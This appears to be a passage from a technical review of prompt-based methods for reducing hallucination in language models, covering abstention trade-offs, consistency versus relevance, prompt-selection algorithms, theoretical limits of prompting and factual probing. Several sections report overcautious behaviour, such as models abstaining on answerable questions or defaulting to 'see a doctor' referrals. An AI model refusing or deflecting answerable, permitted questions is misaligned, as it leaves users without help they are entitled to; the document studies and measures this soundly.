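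Setiawan's False Abstention Cost measures how often a model abstains under other conditions on questions it answers correctly with good passages. With two of the five passages replaced by irrelevant ones, it was 2.2% without an instruction to abstain and 8.7% with one. Asking the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient raised it to 11.5%. Another method had the model abstain whenever its answer from the passages conflicted with a confident answer from memory. This reduced answers based on the false passage to 13.3%, but raised the False Abstention Cost to 55.7%.

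According to *Dr. No* (2026), an abstention prompt made vision-language models much better at declining unanswerable questions in one dataset, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

Current large models differ widely in how often they abstain under the same prompt. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as an option. When the right answer was among the choices, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1% and OpenAI's Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

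Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present, but abstaining is reasonable if the model can't identify that answer. Their figures imply that when the right answer was available, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, while Sol, which answered nearly all of them, was right on about 58%. Astra's abstentions therefore seem fairly selective, although it gave far fewer right answers overall (about 34% of the questions against Sol's 58%). No expert checked the questions, so some of the answers marked as right may be wrong.

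An overly cautious model can also correct users who are right. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared ways to make models challenge false premises, including system messages optimised with GEPA. In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on normal ones.

Benchmarks make this trade look better than it is because too many of their questions contain false premises. Wang and colleagues found false premises in about 13% of a sample of 100 real user questions. At that rate, a prompt that loses one point on normal questions must gain 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on questions with false premises to break even, which is impossible on their five-point scale. The prompt that simply asked the model to answer the question had the best overall score.

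### Comparing prompts at the same answer rate

A prompt can change how often a model abstains without making it better at choosing which questions to refuse. To measure this ability separately, Pan, Xu and colleagues proposed the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse harder questions, and around 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. To estimate it, they ran each model twice, the second time requiring an answer to every question it had refused.

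One study tested four system messages, from bold to cautious, on SimpleQA. For the five models reported in detail, the gap in refusal rate between the most and least cautious messages averaged 98% of the mean rate. The more cautious message always lowered the F-score, by an average of 54%. The Refusal Index changed by an average of 18%, rising for three models and falling for two. It rose most for Gemma 3 12B, by 42%, so wording may sometimes improve a model's choice of which questions to refuse. For most of the models, though, the prompt mainly changed how many questions they refused, and the F-score fell with the more cautious wording whether or not those choices got worse.

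Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, recommend comparing methods when they answer the same share of questions. One model might answer 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has fewer hallucinations, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A similar test of RCSP would compare the model with and without the soft prompt, withholding the original model's least confident answers until both versions abstained equally often. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* does not include such a test, so it is unclear whether RCSP is any better than a simple confidence threshold for deciding when to abstain.

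Zhang and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a 2023 method that learns a soft prompt to improve a model's answers and separately learns to score them. An operator can then make the system more or less cautious by changing the score threshold, without training a new prompt. The tests covered only models with up to 2.7 billion weights.

When the model has a source document, its internal activations can provide the score. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) averaged a frozen model's activations for passages that contained the answer, subtracted the average for passages that did not, and used the difference to score new inputs. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 83% of the resulting decisions to answer or abstain were correct. The method's accuracy fell by less than three points on average on datasets it had not been fitted to, and it still beat asking the model whether its passage was sufficient.

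## Choosing a prompt when consistency and relevance conflict

A prompt can raise factual consistency just by making the model claim less. Instructions to abstain do this, and so did SynTra's learned message in Vicuna's clinical reports. A prompt can also make the model copy its source, or follow a source that is wrong. An operator therefore needs a rule for choosing between prompts that do well on different measures.

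### Asking for more detail

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, revised the prompt of an overcautious system to get more detailed answers. MAM-AI answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, using Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that runs on a phone. With the original prompt, the model told the user to see a doctor in 32.7% of 312 test cases from Kenya. Its answers conveyed only 14% of the key facts in the experts' answers.

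Ren's new prompt stated that the user was a clinician and required the model to recommend specific first-line treatment before any referral. "See a doctor" answers fell to 3.2% and coverage of key facts doubled to 28%. Potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, or about nine more cases.

A longer version of the prompt also gave the model a structure for the consultation. Here are the results for three models with the original prompt and the longer version:

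| Model | Key facts conveyed | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.9% → 33.8% | 12.8% → 17.0% | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 29.7% → 38.9% | 24.4% → 28.8% | 4 → 15 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.5% → 55.3% | 8.3% → 4.2% | 1 → 0 |

A second model rechecked Gemma 3n's dangerous answers. It confirmed all 4 from the original prompt but only about 7 of the 15 from the new one, so the real increase was probably smaller. These counts measure harm, not agreement with a source. Still, the large model improved on every measure with the same prompt that made Gemma 3n more dangerous, so a trade-off measured on one model may not exist on another. Ren attributes the difference to whether a model can add clinical detail without inventing unsupported claims.

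### Copying the source

A gain in consistency may come only from more copying. To test for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, plotted faithfulness against abstractiveness, which is how far a summary departs from the source's wording. The curve shows how faithful a system's summaries would be if it merely copied more or less. At the same level of abstractiveness, recent methods for improving faithfulness were not consistently more faithful than the curve predicted. A selector they trained to pick faithful but abstractive summaries was.

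*UniSumEval* (2024) repeated the comparison with newer systems and human ratings of faithfulness. The trade-off appeared in older summarisation models and in open-source language models, but not in proprietary ones.

Copying can also be the aim. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, wrote prompts that make a frozen model build its answer from the source's own sentences. CP-Order selects relevant sentences and puts them in order, with nothing in between. CP-Refine has the model write a draft, review it for copying, consistency, relevance and fluency, and revise it until a copying score passes a threshold. The table compares them with a prompt that asks for citations. Consistency is the average of MiniCheck and AlignScore over three datasets, and lower perplexity is better:

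| Model | Consistency: citations | CP-Order | CP-Refine | Perplexity: citations | CP-Order | CP-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.6 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 25.4 | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 26.1 |

CP-Refine scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower on consistency than CP-Order, but its perplexity was much lower on every model. Most operators would probably accept that trade-off. However, both checkers compare the answer with the source, so copied text scores well almost automatically. Long and colleagues also say that CP-Refine balances consistency and relevance better, but the results table they cite for this has no relevance scores.

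Readers may not mind some extra copying. *BLooP* (2026) changes how a frozen model picks its next word so that its summaries reuse more of the source's phrasing. The summaries became more faithful and less abstractive, and human raters found no loss of readability.

### When more factual means less consistent

If a document is wrong, an output cannot be both consistent with it and factual. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods that make a model more factual also make it ignore its prompt. DoLa and ICD adjust next-word probabilities, while ITI and TruthX edit the model's activations. None of the methods changes the prompt or the weights.

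To measure consistency, they used MQuAKE, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and put false statements in the prompt. One prompt says that Stan Lee created the television programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the US is German. It then asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. The answer counts as right if it is German. These are the results for Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights:

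| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | FActScore | MQuAKE, ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 32.7% |

TruthX raised accuracy on TruthfulQA the most and lowered it on MQuAKE the most. But DoLa and ITI also lost about 14 points on MQuAKE without improving on either factuality measure shown here, so the loss doesn't come only from improving factuality. (DoLa did improve on other versions of the TruthfulQA score.) The largest fall Bi and colleagues report is 67.9%, for TruthX when the model reasoned step by step. That is a relative fall, from 82.5% to 26.5%, whereas most of the other falls in the same table are in percentage points.

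A factuality method should cause some of this loss, because the statements in the prompt are false. The loss is a problem when the document is right and the model's memory is out of date. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), who introduced ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found that even without a document in the prompt, it made answers more truthful but could make them less helpful. They adjusted its strength to balance the two.

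Prompts designed to make models follow the supplied text also make them follow false text, according to *FutureBench* (2026). Such prompts can also cause models to misread the passage. In *FaithfulRAG* (2025), a prompting method called Opin(Instr) reduced the errors it targeted by 6.0% but increased misreadings by 2.8%. COIECD, a decoding method, reduced the same errors by 8.6% but increased misreadings by as much as 12.8%.

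More recent work lets the user decide which goal applies. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a truth mode, in which the model can override a misleading passage, and a strict mode for users who ask the model to follow the passage even if it is misleading. The researchers score the two modes against different answers because discounting the passage would improve performance in truth mode but hurt it in strict mode.

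A prompt can also tell the model where its sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) fed conflicts in the evidence back to four models and asked them to answer again. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose for all four, by at most 4.1 points over plain retrieval.

### A weighted sum, a floor and a front

Suppose an operator has tested five prompts for summarising reports. These scores are invented and run from 0 to 100:

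| Prompt | Consistency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Copy the most important sentence | 98 | 40 | 69 |
| B: Include only what the report states outright | 92 | 68 | 80 |
| C: List the findings, then summarise the list | 84 | 72 | 78 |
| D: Cover every main finding | 78 | 88 | 83 |
| E: Be accurate and concise | 76 | 70 | 73 |

**A weighted sum** turns the two scores into one:

score = w × consistency + (1 − w) × relevance

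With equal weights (w = 0.5), D has the highest score. B has the highest score if w is between about 0.59 and 0.82, and A does if w is above that range. C never has the highest score, whatever the value of w, although no other prompt beats it on both measures.

The reason is that C lies below the straight line from B to D on a graph of the two scores. The midpoint of that line is 85 for consistency and 78 for relevance, both higher than C's scores. An operator who cares only about averages could therefore do better than C by using B for half the reports and D for the other half. But half the readers would then get summaries from a prompt with a relevance of 68, which may not be acceptable.

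Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) point out in *MO-CAPO* that the weights are also hard to set in advance. They depend on the scales of the scores. If the candidates' AlignScores range from 0.65 to 0.95 and their ROUGE scores from 0.14 to 0.16, equal weights give ROUGE almost no influence on the choice. Weighted sums remain common because they are simple. *PREMISE* (2025), for example, uses one to balance correct answers against short reasoning in mathematics.

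**A floor** is a minimum score on one measure. The operator picks the prompt that scores highest on the other measure among those that meet the floor. If relevance must be at least 70, then C, D and E qualify, and the operator picks C because it is the most consistent of the three. This method suits an operator who can specify the minimum that readers need. Its drawback is that it excludes a prompt that falls just short, however well that prompt scores on the other measure. B is eight points more consistent than C but misses the floor by two points, which may be less than the measurement error. The floor can also be set on consistency instead of relevance. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, train models to accept a factuality requirement along with each question, and then measure how informative the answers are.

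The Pareto front contains A, B, C and D. E drops out because C and D each beat it on both measures. The operator still has to choose, but can now see how much consistency or relevance each choice gives up. Moving from C to B gains eight points of consistency and loses four of relevance, which an operator might well accept. From the same five prompts, an operator would therefore choose D with equal weights, C with a floor, and possibly B after looking at the front.

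### Spending fewer tests on bad prompts

All three rules need scores, which require running the model many times. Testing 100 prompts on 300 documents each takes 30,000 summaries, most of them from prompts too weak to be chosen. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, reduce this waste with bandit algorithms, which are named after slot machines. Each prompt is like a machine with an unknown average payout, and each test is like one pull of the lever. The algorithm has to find a good prompt within a fixed number of tests.

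Their first algorithm, GENSEC, looks for the prompt with the highest main score among those above a floor on a second score:

1. Start with all the candidate prompts. Fix the number of rounds, the number of tests in each round and the number of prompts to keep after it.
2. Share the round's tests among the remaining prompts.
3. For each test, draw a random document, run the model with the prompt and calculate both scores.
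4. Estimate every remaining prompt's average on both scores.
5. Put the prompts that appear to meet the floor first, in order of their main score. Put the others after them, in order of how close they come to the floor.
6. Keep the top of this list, drop the rest and go back to step 2. Stop when one prompt remains.

One schedule halves the number of prompts after each round of testing. With 100 prompts and 1,000 tests, this gives seven rounds of about 143 tests. Each prompt gets one or two tests in the first round, and the two remaining prompts get about 71 each in the last, whereas dividing the tests equally would give every prompt ten in total.

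The simple version of step 4, CSR, averages each prompt's own results. The more elaborate version, MLP-CSR, trains a small neural network to predict scores from the prompt's embedding, so testing one prompt also provides information about similar ones.

Li and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the best prompt falls exponentially with the number of tests, provided that the scores are a linear function of the prompt's features. The difficulty depends on a gap, Δ. For a prompt x, with main score μ₁, second score μ₂, floor τ and best qualifying prompt x*,

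Δ(x) = min{ max[τ − μ₂(x), μ₁(x*) − μ₁(x)], μ₂(x*) − τ }

The inner part measures how clearly x fails, either by falling below the floor or by having a lower main score. The last term is the margin by which the best prompt exceeds the floor. The number of tests needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap among the candidates.

In the invented example, with consistency as the main score and a relevance floor of 70, C clears the floor by two points, which is the smallest gap. If the operator lowers the floor to 60, B becomes the best prompt and the smallest gap grows to 8, so the same guarantee needs about a sixteenth as many tests. An operator who has no strong reason for an exact floor could run far fewer tests by avoiding one that the best candidates barely clear.

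GENPSI, the second algorithm, looks for the whole front. It allocates tests and estimates scores in the same way as the first, but uses a different rule to drop prompts, based on a gap calculated for each one. For a prompt that seems to be off the front, the gap is the number of points it would have to gain on every measure to reach the front. E's gap is two points, so it is a borderline case. For a prompt that seems to be on the front, the gap reflects how close it is to being beaten by another prompt, or to beating one. Empirical Gap Elimination, the earlier method that GENPSI generalises, stops testing the prompts with the largest gaps first, because their status is clearest, and uses the remaining tests on the doubtful cases.

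### What the bandit experiments measured

Li and colleagues had Llama 3 write 200 prompts for summarising text, removed the irrelevant ones and cut the set to 100. They tested these on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, two sets of news articles, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They report that GENSEC achieved over 80% of the best qualifying prompt's value on one task and over 90% on the other, while testing all prompts equally achieved 20% to 50%.

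The experiments used ROUGE-L as the main score and set a minimum for brevity, a score that falls from 1 to 0 as a summary gets longer. Neither measures consistency. ROUGE-L is also a weak measure of relevance, since it had low agreement with experts in the SummEval study. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites work by Maynez and colleagues that found no correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness. The experiments therefore support GENSEC as a way to run fewer tests, but provide no evidence that it reduces hallucination.

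The percentages also come from the two most favourable of four combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs with 100 prompts and 1,000 tests. The reward is the chosen prompt's ROUGE-L if its brevity is at least 90% of the floor, and zero otherwise:

| Dataset and model | Equal testing | CSR | MLP-CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Gemma 7B | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
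| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 8B | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| XSum, Llama 3 8B | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.157 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Gemma 7B | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.072 |

Equal testing did almost as well as GENSEC on XSum with Llama 3. Every method did badly on CNN/DailyMail with Gemma, where the standard errors suggest that even MLP-CSR found an acceptable prompt in fewer than a third of its runs.

Equal testing scores low in the first two rows mainly because it often picks a prompt that falls below the floor, which scores zero. With only ten tests each, some of the 100 prompts will appear to meet the floor by luck. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the chosen prompts produce summaries with a third or a ninth of the quality.

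The researchers measured the front's hypervolume, which with two scores is the area of the graph that its prompts equal or beat. With eight or ten tests per prompt, GENPSI recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume, compared with a percentage in the low to mid 80s for equal testing.

Hypervolume can stay high even when a search misses useful prompts. In the invented example, the full front has a hypervolume of 8,080. D alone covers 6,864, or 85%. Without C the front still covers 8,056, or 99.7%, although C is the prompt chosen with a floor of 70. Reaching 90% of the full hypervolume therefore doesn't show whether the search has found the particular compromise an operator needs.

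Neither algorithm depends on ROUGE or brevity. An operator could use AlignScore as the main score and set a minimum for coverage of key facts. But both algorithms only choose among finished prompts, so the set must already contain one that balances consistency and relevance well.

### Evolving a set of prompts

Evolutionary methods write new prompts as they search. Most that optimise for several objectives use NSGA-II, a general algorithm from 2002. A language model combines and rewrites existing prompts, and NSGA-II sorts old and new ones together into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front that would remain if the first were removed, and so on. NSGA-II keeps the best layers, and when only part of a layer fits, it selects prompts with few close neighbours to keep the set varied.

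*MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) searched for prompts that were both short and accurate for classifying Portuguese film reviews. On one model, it found an 11-token prompt with 97% accuracy, the same as the best prompt from a search for accuracy alone, which had 16 tokens. But the whole experiment used the same 100 reviews, so it doesn't show whether the prompts work on new ones.

MO-CAPO, the method of Büssing and colleagues, saves tests in a similar way to the bandits. It tries each new prompt on a few examples at a time and stops when a similar prompt already on the front beats it. It used about 90 examples per prompt on average, compared with 300 for their NSGA-II baseline. In 8 of 12 combinations of task and model, it found a better set of prompts for the same budget.

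The two objectives were task performance and the cost of running the prompt. Without the charge for input tokens, the prompts more than doubled in length on one task and more than tripled on another.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) added a Pareto front for accuracy, prompt length and safety to GEPA's search loop and tested the result on arithmetic problems with GPT-4o mini. With three candidate prompts per step, accuracy on new problems averaged 39.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. With five candidates, the average rose to 55.6% and the standard deviation to 17.5 points. The starting prompt scored 62.4%, so neither search was worth running with only 30 training examples. The five-candidate figures come from three runs, but the variation between them shows that a single successful search is weak evidence for the method.

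None of these experiments used consistency and relevance as the two objectives. Büssing and colleagues list other searches with several objectives, such as style, emotion and security.

### Checking a claim of "no loss of relevance"

A paper claiming that a new prompt improves consistency without reducing relevance should report both measures for the old and new prompts on the same held-out documents, with an interval for each difference. A statistically insignificant drop in relevance does not show that relevance was preserved. If the change in relevance varies between documents with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval from 100 documents is about four points either way, so a measured change of zero is compatible with a loss of nearly four points. Narrowing the interval to one point either way takes about 1,540 documents. The researchers should state beforehand how large a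 loss they would accept, then show that the interval excludes a larger one.

The relevance measure must detect the kind of loss that is likely. Measuring coverage of key facts would reveal omissions that ROUGE or embedding similarity could miss. Output length and abstention rates should be reported alongside it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) offers a useful test of abstention, asking each question once with a passage that supports an answer and once with a passage that does not. A prompt that only makes the model more cautious will improve results when the passage does not support an answer and worsen them when it does. Most of the 39 models in that benchmark tended to answer too often, so many of them have room to improve when the passage does not support an answer.

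The test should also control for copying. An operator could vary the amount of quotation requested in the original prompt, plot consistency against copying as Ladhak and colleagues did, and check whether the new prompt lies above the curve. If the documents may contain errors, the operator should include some with false statements and score factuality separately from consistency.

Finally, readers need to know how the researchers chose the winning prompt, including the weights or floor fixed before the test, the number of searches and the scores of the other leading candidates. When a search returns a whole front, some of its prompts will fall behind others on new data. Büssing and colleagues handle this by choosing a prompt on the development data for each of 500 possible preferences, then scoring that same prompt on the test data. This is closer to what an operator experiences than redrawing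 the front after seeing the test results.

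## What a prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

Choosing carefully between prompts helps only if at least one of them can fix the hallucination. Some hallucinations may be impossible to fix with a prompt because the model's weights lack the necessary fact or skill. What a prompt can fix depends partly on how it affects the model's processing of the rest of the text.

### One attention head and one added vector

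Modern language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector that every layer updates, and attention heads move information between tokens. When a head updates a token, it gives each available token j a score sⱼ, which depends on how well the two tokens match, and a value vⱼ, which is the information that token j can pass on. The head turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the values:

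aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ)

t = Σ aⱼvⱼ

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when a prompt adds one more vector, with score s₀ and value v₀. The original scores stay the same, but the sum in the denominator now includes exp(s₀). If the new vector takes a share a₀ of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the factor 1 − a₀, so

new output = a₀v₀ + (1 − a₀)t

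Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the added vector takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.4 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of four to one. No choice of s₀ or v₀ can alter that ratio, but fine-tuning can because it changes the model parameters that produce the scores.

An added vector can still match a fine-tuned model's output on one input, but the same vector can fail on another. Suppose the two values are the numbers 10 and 0, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the original output is 8. Fine-tuning that swapped the weights would change the output to 2. An added vector with v₀ = −4 that takes half the attention would do the same, since 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 8 = 2. If the values are reversed, the original output is 2 and the fine-tuned model gives 8, but the added vector gives −1. The added vector always pulls the output towards the same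 v₀, and the text affects only how strongly.

This result covers one layer and assumes that the vectors entering it are the same with and without the prompt, which is true only of the first layer. By the second, the prompt has shifted the vectors of the tokens that follow it, so the relative weights can change. Petrov and colleagues show that this gives a prompt some control over which tokens get more weight in the second layer. Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt still can't change the learned rule for matching one token with another.

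### Selecting a skill the model already has

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers using prefix-tuning, which puts learned vectors at the start of every layer. Prefix-tuning can do anything that a soft prompt or text in the same position can do, so its failures apply to them too.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort them into descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. With the prefix, the model still gave most attention to the smallest digits first.

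Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. The researchers trained another model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without indicating which one each example required. It picked the right task about a quarter of the time. A learned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

In a deeper model, a prefix also combined two skills the model already had, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% on a new task, counting how often each digit occurred. The small number of adjustable values does not explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%.

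*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* treats a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing. The researchers trained networks on flips of coins with every possible bias. A prefix of six learned vectors was enough to make a network predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 almost perfectly. Changing the weights could prepare the network equally well for a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, but no prefix could, because more evidence narrows the prediction to a single bias.

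An instruction such as "use only the document" may work by selecting a way of writing that the model has already learned. The evidence comes from toy models, though, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits of prompting apply to large ones.

### Theorems that prompts can do almost anything

Other theoretical results seem to suggest the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function that does not change too abruptly, given the right prompt for that function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt.

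These proofs use model weights chosen for the purpose. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a prefix can make even a single attention head approximate any continuous function, but they constructed the "pretrained" weights by hand. The prompts can also be far too long to use. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculated that one such construction needs a prompt whose length is a number with about 10^640 digits to memorise two very short input-output pairs. Proving that a suitable prefix exists also does not show that training can find it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out.

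Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. Each vector in the prompt stores an example input and its answer, and attention averages the answers, giving more weight to examples close to the query. For a function of ten variables, halving the error bound takes at least 64 times as many vectors.

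A prompt like this is a lookup table, and the model only does the averaging. The model could use it to answer factual questions, but only because somebody had put the answers in the prompt. Meyer and colleagues prove that, for any transformer, the number of input-output pairs a prompt can make it memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also proved that a prompt much longer than the answer can drown out the question. A prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss on that answer, so they advise keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's.

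The result on short prompts is about the loss, which measures how well the model predicts each word of a given answer from the words before it. A short prompt that changes only the opening of the model's own answer, for example to "The report does not state", can still change everything the model writes afterwards, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds.

Yu and colleagues also give a bound on how many examples a search needs to guarantee that a prompt will perform similarly on new ones. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 195,000 examples to keep the difference in performance within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Real searches use tens or hundreds, but the bound covers the worst case, so a prompt from a small search may still generalise.

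### Before or after the document

Most current language models read from left to right, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The suffixes that Ho and colleagues found came after the document, so they could change how the model used the document but not how it encoded it. A system message comes first, so it can affect how the model encodes every sentence of the document. For example, the model may encode the same sentence differently after a request to check dates than after a request to translate.

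A suffix has the advantage that its tokens can attend to the document, so from the second layer on their values can differ between documents and shift the output in different directions. The vectors of a system message are the same for every document, because the model calculates them before processing any. Because of this difference, Petrov and colleagues warn that their limits may not apply to text or soft prompts placed after the input, and leave open which position is more powerful.

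*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) compared learned vectors placed before the input with learned vectors placed between the input and the output, and those placed between did worse. But they were fixed at every layer, so they could not affect how the model encoded the input or use information from it. A text suffix might do better because the model processes it in the context of the input.

### Missing facts, failed recall and misreading

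What a prompt can do about a hallucination depends on its cause. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate wrong answers a model gives when it lacks the fact from those it gives despite having it. They found that the second kind was common across models and datasets.

A prompt can help most when a model has encoded a fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of those facts. The main obstacle was recall, which depended on how the question was asked. Letting a model reason before answering helped.

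Smaller models also encode facts that they don't output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and trained a simple classifier to recognise right answers from each model's internal activations. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

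Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so a different prompt might bring out some of these answers. However, they trained the classifier on about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, such as who wrote a book or who made a product. Patterns in those questions may explain part of the gap, although the researchers chose types whose answers are hard to guess.

Rewording a prompt cannot retrieve a fact the model never learned. The prompt can only supply the fact or encourage the model to abstain. Teaching the model the fact permanently requires changing its weights.

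Misreading a document is a different problem, because the fact is already in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a common distinction between statements that contradict a source and additions that nobody can verify from it. An instruction to stick to the source might well reduce additions, since most models can already write that way. Contradictions may be harder to prevent. The earlier summary about Philips and Amazon, for example, attached the sales and the investigation to the wrong company. A prompt may help if the model can keep track of who did what but does so unreliably, though the sorting experiments suggest that a prompt will not be enough if the model lacks the attention patterns to do so.

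### "Facts" from a model that knows nothing

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed why a model may not be recalling more facts when an optimised prompt raises its score on factual questions. Their method, OptiPrompt, learns a soft prompt for each of the 41 relations that Shin and colleagues used for AutoPrompt, such as a person's native language or the continent a place is on. With OptiPrompt, BERT gave the right answer for 48.6% of test facts, compared with 42.2% with AutoPrompt's tokens and 31.1% with hand-written prompts.

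They then replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and trained new prompts for it. This model still answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT. Nearly all of its correct answers came from repeating the most common answer for a relation, which the prompts had learned from their training examples. Antarctica, for example, is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later found that a prefix trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also seemed to learn the most common label.

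To estimate how much this matters in the trained model, Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that simple models could predict from the training examples alone. The table gives BERT's accuracy on each group:

| Prompt | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the predictable facts and only 2.4 on the others, so most of its improvement probably came from better guessing. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the other facts, which is better evidence of improved recall. That evidence is still uncertain, because those facts may follow subtler patterns that the simple models missed.

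The same tendency can create hallucinations. With the hand-written prompt, BERT completed "Snowdon is located in" with "Wales", which is true, although the expected answer was a continent. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, it answered "Antarctica". Even adding the word "a" to a prompt about the position a person held raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" was the right answer to only 27.3% of the questions.

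An operator who optimises a prompt on question-and-answer pairs should therefore check whether the model now gives the most common answers more often. Scoring questions with uncommon answers separately would show whether the model has become better at recalling facts or only at guessing.

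## Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model skills that no prompt could bring out. However, developers who want fewer hallucinations mostly use it to make a model favour the more accurate of the outputs it can already produce. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on outputs that a person or a program has checked. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers with fewer false or unsupported claims.

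### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give another reason why training on ordinary text can favour guessing. Asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, a model that always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but it gets a very high loss if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and places, some of them wrong, gets a lower loss. Their alternative, FactTune, trains on pairs of answers ranked by truthfulness:

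1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each answer into atomic claims.
3. Score each answer. One version uses FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times, and takes the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
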